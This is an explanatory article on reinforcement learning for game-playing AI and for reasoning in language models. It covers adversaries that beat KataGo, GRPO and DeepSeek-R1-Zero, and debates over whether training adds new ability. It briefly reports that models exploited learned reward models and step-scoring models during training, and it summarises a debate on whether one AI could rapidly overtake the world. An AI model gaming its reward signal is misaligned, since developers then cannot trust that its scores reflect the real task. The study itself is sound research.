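The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to play only against KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network but didn't need to see its parameters. A new adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so they started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to later ones as it began to win. Self-play provides well-matched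 opponents automatically, but here the researchers had to choose them by hand.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, ending the game, while the adversary still had stones scattered in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally treat those stones as dead, but the Tromp-Taylor rules count them. Because this could be seen as a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

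The second adversary won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the second adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% of 1,052 |
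| 1 million simulations | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million simulations, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

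Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that strong play in Go is mostly transitive. Another reading is that the spinning top does narrow at the highest level, but KataGo is not as close to perfect play as its rating suggests. A rating measures *average-case* strength, the typical result against the opponents a program usually meets. *Worst-case* strength is the result against whichever opponent does best against it:

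worst-case strength = min over all opponents σ of f(KataGo, σ)

Here f is the average result, from −1 for certain defeat to +1 for certain victory. KataGo's average-case strength is far above any person's, but its average result against the second adversary is about −0.9 at 4,096 simulations. Self-play had not revealed the weakness, probably because neither side could exploit it. More search helped only somewhat, probably because KataGo's network misjudges these rings in the same direction each time, so averaging its evaluations does not cancel the errors.

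### Attempts to repair KataGo

The developer of KataGo responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

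Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

- **More training on hand-picked positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples, including some from newer attacks. A further adversary still won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, at 65,536 simulations per move. Another had beaten the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
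- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the result. The last adversary won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 simulations.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a new Go program on a transformer, a type of network that processes images differently from KataGo's. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary using the ring trick, also at 65,536 simulations.

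Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused it. A program that plays only against an opponent that reasons as it does is unlikely to explore unfamiliar positions. Self-play made each game informative, but it may also have kept training from exposing the weakness.

The defences made attacks harder. One adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 simulations won 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little computing. Over the rounds of attack and defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Both Tseng's group and Wang and colleagues also suggest training methods designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, which have worked in poker and Stratego, two games with hidden information.

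### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to depend on a lot of specialised knowledge and many components, developed by many organisations.

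Soon after DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the result supported his side of the debate. DeepMind, a single laboratory using a fairly simple design, had discarded all the knowledge Go players had built up over centuries and got a better player. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

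Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had many such tools, such as methods for sorting lists, and each was superhuman at its own task. Most real problems, he argued, require complicated combinations of these tools, so finding another one is little evidence of how soon a single system could do most of the work in an economy. He thought the best evidence would come from how complicated already broad systems, such as the human brain, turned out to be.

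Part of the disagreement is about the simulator and the exact result. Yudkowsky granted that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but doubted that learning about the outside world would hold a fast AI back for long. A Go program can generate as much experience as its computers allow, but a medical researcher who thinks faster still has to wait just as long for patients to recover. How much this matters depends on how much useful knowledge people can get only through slow observation.

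The other part is breadth, and a program that plays one game offers little evidence about it. Language models have since provided mixed evidence. A single design now handles many subjects, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but the models learned them from text that people had accumulated over centuries, which is closer to Hanson's.

### Six questions for a language task

| Feature of Go | What it gave AlphaGo Zero | A system that lacked it, and what it used | What to ask of a language task |
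|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap result | A reward for millions of games without human checking | Language models trained on human preferences: a model that predicts those preferences | Can software mark the answer, and is a full mark always deserved? |
| Perfect simulator | Look-ahead search, which improved the policy | MuZero: a learned simulator. QZero: values learned from stored games | Can the model try a step and see the real consequences, cheaply and often? |
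| Short list of legal moves | Good moves found by chance early in training | AlphaStar: human games as a starting point | Do the model's first attempts succeed often enough to learn from? |
| Full information | Positions it could judge from the board alone | AlphaStar: a league of varied opponents | Does the model have all the facts that determine the right answer? |
| Two players with opposed interests | A goal that did not depend on human conventions | Diplodocus: a penalty for straying from human play | Does success depend on what other people want or expect? |
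| Opponent at the right level | Informative games throughout training | The adversaries that beat KataGo: a series of stronger and stronger versions of KataGo | Where will suitably difficult problems come from, and will they expose blind spots? |

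## How is the same loop built for a language model?

A language model attempts a question instead of playing a game. It writes a **reasoning trace**, the text in which it works towards an answer, and then gives the answer. A checker replaces the rules of Go. It can be an answer key for mathematics, a set of tests for code, or a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every step of a formal proof.

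Search is harder to replace. The usual substitute is to have the model attempt the same question many times and train it towards the attempts that succeeded.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | A game | A reasoning trace and an answer |
| One choice | A move, from at most 362 options | A token (a word or part of a word), from many thousands of options |
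| What decides the result | The rules of Go | An answer key, test suite or proof assistant |
| Source of better choices | A search before every move | Comparing many attempts at one question |
| Source of new problems | Games against itself | Usually a fixed collection of questions |

### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) described the loop in a form that does not depend on Go. They developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero and called it **expert iteration**. A fast neural network, the *apprentice*, learns to match the choices of a slow look-ahead search, the *expert*. The apprentice then guides the expert's next round of searches, as in AlphaGo Zero.

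They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. A network trained to imitate a plain search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the same network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Running the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version.

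According to Anthony and colleagues, each round is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice and by how much of that gap the apprentice closes. To use the method on language, developers had to find an expert that was better than the model.

### STaR: learning from reasoning that worked

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman et al., 2022) builds the expert from the model itself and a set of known answers. Prompted with a few worked examples, the model writes reasoning and an answer for each of many questions. The method keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

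The training step is ordinary imitation, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains. For each attempt that passes, training reduces:

loss = −log π(reasoning, answer | question)

When the model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues told it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning too, so it could learn from questions it had failed. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that STaR's gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

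*STaR* also reports two weaknesses. The model has to succeed sometimes before the loop can start, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not do so even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and the method then trains on whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses.

STaR discards wrong attempts, apart from retrying those problems with a hint. Its successor, V-STaR, uses the wrong attempts to train a second model that judges solutions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that this improves accuracy by 4% to 17% on common code and mathematics tests.

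### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, but published few details of the method.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes two models. DeepSeek-R1 was meant for general use. **DeepSeek-R1-Zero** was an experiment and is the closer of the two to AlphaGo Zero. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates human-written answers. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

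The prompt told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason. The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct result and one for the required format. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are difficult to check automatically when they are in ordinary prose. (A proof assistant solves this for formal proofs, and DeepMind's AlphaProof trains with one.)

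Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps, that is about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. DeepSeek-AI puts the cost at about $202,000 in rented computing, excluding the far larger job of pretraining the base model.

### How GRPO turns marks into training

R1-Zero learned through **Group Relative Policy Optimization**, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The comparison gives each answer an *advantage*:

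advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

- Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = **+1.73**.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = **−0.58**.

Training raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions a small constant that stabilises the standard deviation, which prevents division by zero in this case.

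| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but the model needs enough attempts to produce one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods use.

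The full objective adds two restraints. Averaged over the group, training maximises:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βD

*A* is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If ε is 0.2, once a right answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain. This discourages large changes based on a few samples. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. For R1-Zero, β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but did not tie it to its starting point.

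GRPO has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's value output, *v*. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network for this purpose, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that it is also hard to train, because typically only the last token receives a reward. DeepSeek-AI adds that a model may contradict its early reasoning later in the same answer, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

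GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less compute but doesn't clearly train a better model. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close once the researchers tuned that setting.

### What changed during training

On AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics contest for school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human contestant's score, though the best contestants also score much higher than that average.

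The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions, accuracy at the highest difficulty level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

Some of the AIME questions could have been in the pretraining data, which ran to July 2024, months after the contest. DeepSeek-AI removed passages that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. On a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

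The answers also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. The developers initially capped each answer at 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the cap at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped, probably because the old limit had been cutting off some useful reasoning.

As training went on, the model checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as at the start, although longer answers would contain more of them anyway. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, and its use rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI presents this as reasoning behaviour that emerged without anyone teaching it.

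R1-Zero was not rewarded for length, so the simplest explanation is that longer reasoning was right more often. The GRPO formula can also contribute to longer answers. The version that Yang and colleagues give divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so training does less to discourage long failures. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not show this division, so it is unclear whether the effect contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers.

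### Why not use tree search?

DeepSeek's researchers tried to copy AlphaGo Zero more directly. They had the model divide its answers into marked steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible next steps, and trained both the model and a value network on the results.

DeepSeek-AI gives two reasons for the failure. First, there are far more ways to continue a piece of text than a game of chess. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, they could not train a value network accurate enough to guide the search, and without one the loop stopped improving the model. Search with an already trained value network could still help when the model was answering questions, but the researchers could not get it to improve the model repeatedly.

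DeepSeek-AI also tried **process reward models**, which score each step of the reasoning rather than only the final answer. This would have supplied a signal closer to Go's, but it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were often unsatisfactory, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. Once a learned model was scoring the steps, the policy also found ways to exploit it. DeepSeek-AI concluded that the benefits did not justify the extra computing, but cautioned that its failures do not prove either approach unworkable.

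R1-Zero instead does something like a search inside its reasoning trace, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and go back. The finished DeepSeek-R1 does the same and uses more tokens on harder problems. On contest problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's search, this one has no rules that determine when a line of reasoning has failed, so the model has to detect failures itself.

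### One result for thousands of words

AlphaGo Zero's search produces a training target at every move, so a 200-move game supplies 200 sets of move probabilities as well as the final result.

Outcome training provides much less feedback. Suppose R1-Zero writes 16 answers of 8,000 tokens each. The checker marks each answer right or wrong, so the 128,000 tokens yield at most 16 bits of information. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes an algebra mistake, corrects it 2,000 tokens later and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Training also discourages all the good reasoning in an answer when the model slips in the last line.

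This works because useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. The undeserved credit and blame tend to cancel out, but this can take a great many attempts.

Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo using current AI tools, discussed the same contrast in a May 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The episode's description says that simple outcome training requires identifying which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests "a strictly better action" at every move. "Strictly" is too strong, since the search sometimes chooses a worse move, but it does provide more feedback than outcome training.

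Anthony and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in Hex by training two programs from the same starting network. One learned from the search's choice in each position, and the other used REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts all of a player's moves according to who won. The first program, which had a target for each position, learned faster and became stronger. GRPO belongs to the same family of methods as REINFORCE, so language models trained with it learn in roughly the way that did worse in Hex. However, Hex has a perfect simulator and few legal moves, and the result doesn't help developers who cannot get the search to work.

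A fixed set of questions also gets easier as the model improves, unlike a self-play opponent, which stays well matched. If a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right, all 16 of its answers will be right 44% of the time, and the model will then learn nothing from them under GRPO.

### What does "zero" mean here?

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, even when neither player has any skill. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish and get every question wrong, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

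R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. The "zero" means only that the developers gave it no worked solutions to imitate between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Like AlphaStar and unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero began by imitating people.

A head start from pretraining makes a model much more likely to produce correct answers that reinforcement learning can reward. R1-Zero initially averaged 15.6% on AIME. A model with that chance of solving a problem will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts 93% of the time, compared with 1.6% of the time for a model with a 0.1% chance. DeepSeek-AI says the mathematics and code in the pretraining data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. Researchers disagree about whether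 such training also adds new ability. In early experiments with two smaller models, the same method brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

Some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up its reasoning style from them. To test this, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its own developers had tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve reasoning without examples from o1, though this smaller model scored far below R1-Zero.

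### How training has changed since R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went on to build DeepSeek-R1. The developers first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which they had generated with R1-Zero and then had people and another model rewrite and check. They followed this with reinforcement learning, another round of imitation, and a final round of reinforcement learning that included learned models of helpfulness and safety.

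| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, American contest mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese contest mathematics | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests judged by another model | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages helped most with programming contests and general requests. They helped much less with mathematics and science, where R1-Zero was sometimes better. The first round of imitation cut accuracy on AIME to 59.0%, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of examples. Later stages reversed the drop.

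Imitation also worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size that went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. But somebody has to train the stronger model first, and copying it doesn't show how to surpass it.

Later researchers have also altered GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates two popular variants to the original through the group's standard deviation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty for moving away from a reference model and trains a model to use tools, which R1 could not do, while it solves mathematics problems.

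The leading laboratories disclose little about their current methods, but the research that Yang and colleagues survey has moved well beyond single questions with known answers. Some of it uses language models to judge work that has no answer key, often against a written list of criteria. Some has models generate their own tasks. Other research trains **agents**, models that take a series of actions, such as running a program, reading the result and editing a file.

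Agent training brings the loop closer to a game, because the model can observe the consequence of each action before choosing the next. But the model often sees only part of the situation, and training may have to judge dozens of actions, and the reasoning behind them, by one final result. Feedback can also be much slower than in Go, even when it comes from an equally exact test suite. DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run.

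## Does this training add new ability or make old ability reliable?

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero far more accurate on AIME. The model may have learned to solve problems its base model could not, or it may now consistently solve problems the base model solved only occasionally. If this training can only make occasional successes consistent, then, unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, it will stop helping once the model reliably solves every problem the base model could sometimes solve.

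### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually test this by giving both models many attempts at every problem. **pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

Suppose there are ten problems. A base model has a 1% chance of solving each one on any attempt. A trained version always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model's expected score is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

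| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 92 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

Training looks like a very large improvement when the models get one attempt at each problem, but like a loss when they get 256, because the trained model can no longer solve four problems that the base model could occasionally solve.

In practice, researchers draw *n* answers per problem, count the correct ones, *c*, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

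pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of four answers is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, and also tested programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's at 128 attempts.

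They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, using 2,000 competition problems and keeping 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
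| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on the test problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Because accuracy on the training problems kept rising, much of what the model learned later was probably specific to those problems.

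Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The pattern was less strict in programming, where one trained model lost the ability to solve four problems in a sample of 51 but gained one. Five other training algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. Some of them still scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, which suggests that the base model catches up with trained models but does not always overtake them.

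*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with a smaller experiment. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right after training but had previously got wrong when it chose its most likely word at every step. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. The stronger model's solutions apparently contained methods that the smaller one would not have found.

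### Why hard problems teach nothing at first

GRPO learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt and makes *G* attempts, the chance of getting such a mixture is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. The hardest problems, where a new method would help most, therefore contribute least to training. The model can still get better at them by practising related problems, because the same parameters produce all its answers, but it doesn't learn directly from problems it never solves.

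Two groups of researchers have reported ways past this difficulty. One trained for much longer, and the other brought in a teacher.

### Does longer training help?

In 2025, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA published a training method called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning mainly in subjects the base models already know well, and that long training can extend a model's reasoning in other subjects. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. To keep it exploring, they modified GRPO in several ways, including periodically updating the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift.

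*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, retested the ProRL models with as many as 16,384 attempts on some tasks. In one hard puzzle, the model had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. With one attempt, the first ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time and the original model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still outperformed the original at the largest number of attempts tested.

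Those three puzzles were exceptions. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a question once in thousands of attempts may miss it in the next set of attempts. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

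Some apparent gains in such tests come from learning how to format an answer. In a prime factorisation task, for example, the original model often wrote repeated factors as powers, but the checker accepted only multiplication signs. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and corrected for such differences before counting.

For the gains that remained, they suggest that ProRL may have learned to combine skills that the original model had only partly learned. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve it about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve it in 36% of attempts. Making old abilities more reliable can therefore produce what is, in practice, a new ability.

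### Does a teacher help?

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model to get past the lack of successful attempts. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the student learned to imitate them. The researchers then trained the student with GRPO on a wider set of problems. They ran the whole procedure three times.

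On tests, this training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the original models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They failed to solve 38 problems that the original models had solved.

"Solvable" here means that at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, its chance of passing this test rises from 23% to 92%, although it still fails 99% of attempts. That improvement may be enough for GRPO to start working, which is the purpose of the method.

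The study is weaker evidence for self-improvement than its headline result suggests, because the crucial first solutions came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with imitating the teacher alone, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning added. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests but lowered Llama's on all three.

The figures also have problems. Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems for one Qwen model, but its published scores imply 53. Some starting scores look low too. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base over four years of AIME, also with 256 attempts. The test conditions differed, but if a starting score is too low, some of the gain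 after training may have little to do with reasoning.

### What does the trained model do differently?

Zhang and colleagues compared the models token by token to find the source of the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate answers as usual, except that whenever its top choice for the next token differed from the trained model's, it had to use the trained model's choice.

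The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but borrowing the trained model's tokens there recovered 90.5% of the improvement:

| How the answer was produced | Accuracy at one attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
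| Trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

Most of the useful substitutions were ordinary words. The trained model almost always began "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model start with "Alright" produced a third of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

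The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% taken from the trained model came to around 250 tokens per answer. Each of those tokens also influenced everything that came after it, and the answers grew to nearly twice their usual length. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but it needed the trained model's tokens in many places to keep from going wrong.

### Can better sampling replace training?

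If training only makes likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model might do the same. **Power sampling** raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴, or 16, times as likely. Unlike lowering the temperature, which makes each next token more predictable, power sampling favours answers that are likely as a whole.

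Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates these probabilities. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects each change based on how likely the new answer is.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training in three pairs of models. On AIME it did not consistently beat ordinary sampling, and it was no better overall than taking the most likely token at every step. It also often failed in long answers, where the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% and more answers got stuck in repetition.

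This counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which the right answer is already the base model's most likely one and only needs to be made more likely. It does not prove that training created new solutions, because the method only approximates its target and may have failed for that reason. The base model can also be capable of producing a correct answer, but so rarely that sampling weighted towards the most common answers misses it.

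### Training also reduces variety

A model may have several ways to solve a problem. GRPO reinforces the successful answers that the model happens to sample, so it reinforces the most common method most often. That method becomes even more common, while a rarer method that only a few problems require may disappear.

Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of variety by comparing the first 300 characters of 16 responses to each problem. The base model averaged 15.6 different openings per problem, and the trained model averaged 3.2. The number of different final answers per problem also fell, from 9.4 to 8.0.

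Wu and colleagues found that the ProRL model became less certain about its next token on average, even as its final answers became more alike. It could vary its wording and still reach the same result.

They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training on mathematics. Its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On the 2025 AIME, it solved slightly more problems partway through training, then lost that gain. Longer training with the same method can therefore leave a model able to solve fewer problems.

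Better accuracy does not have to reduce variety this much. With 256 attempts, combining Qwen3-4B-Base with its trained version solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model alone and 61.4% for the trained model alone. The lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one model or the other for each whole answer did not help, so the benefit came from combining them within an answer. This takes more computing because both models must run at every step.

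### Why random rewards can raise scores

A model's score can also rise when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards should reinforce wrong answers as readily as right ones, so the improvement had no obvious cause.

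The effect depended heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. The review describes three competing explanations.

**The training method favours existing habits.** GRPO stops raising a token's probability once the token has become, say, 20% more likely. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because 20% more would be 108%. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this imbalance strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason in a style that resembles code, which happens to help with mathematics.

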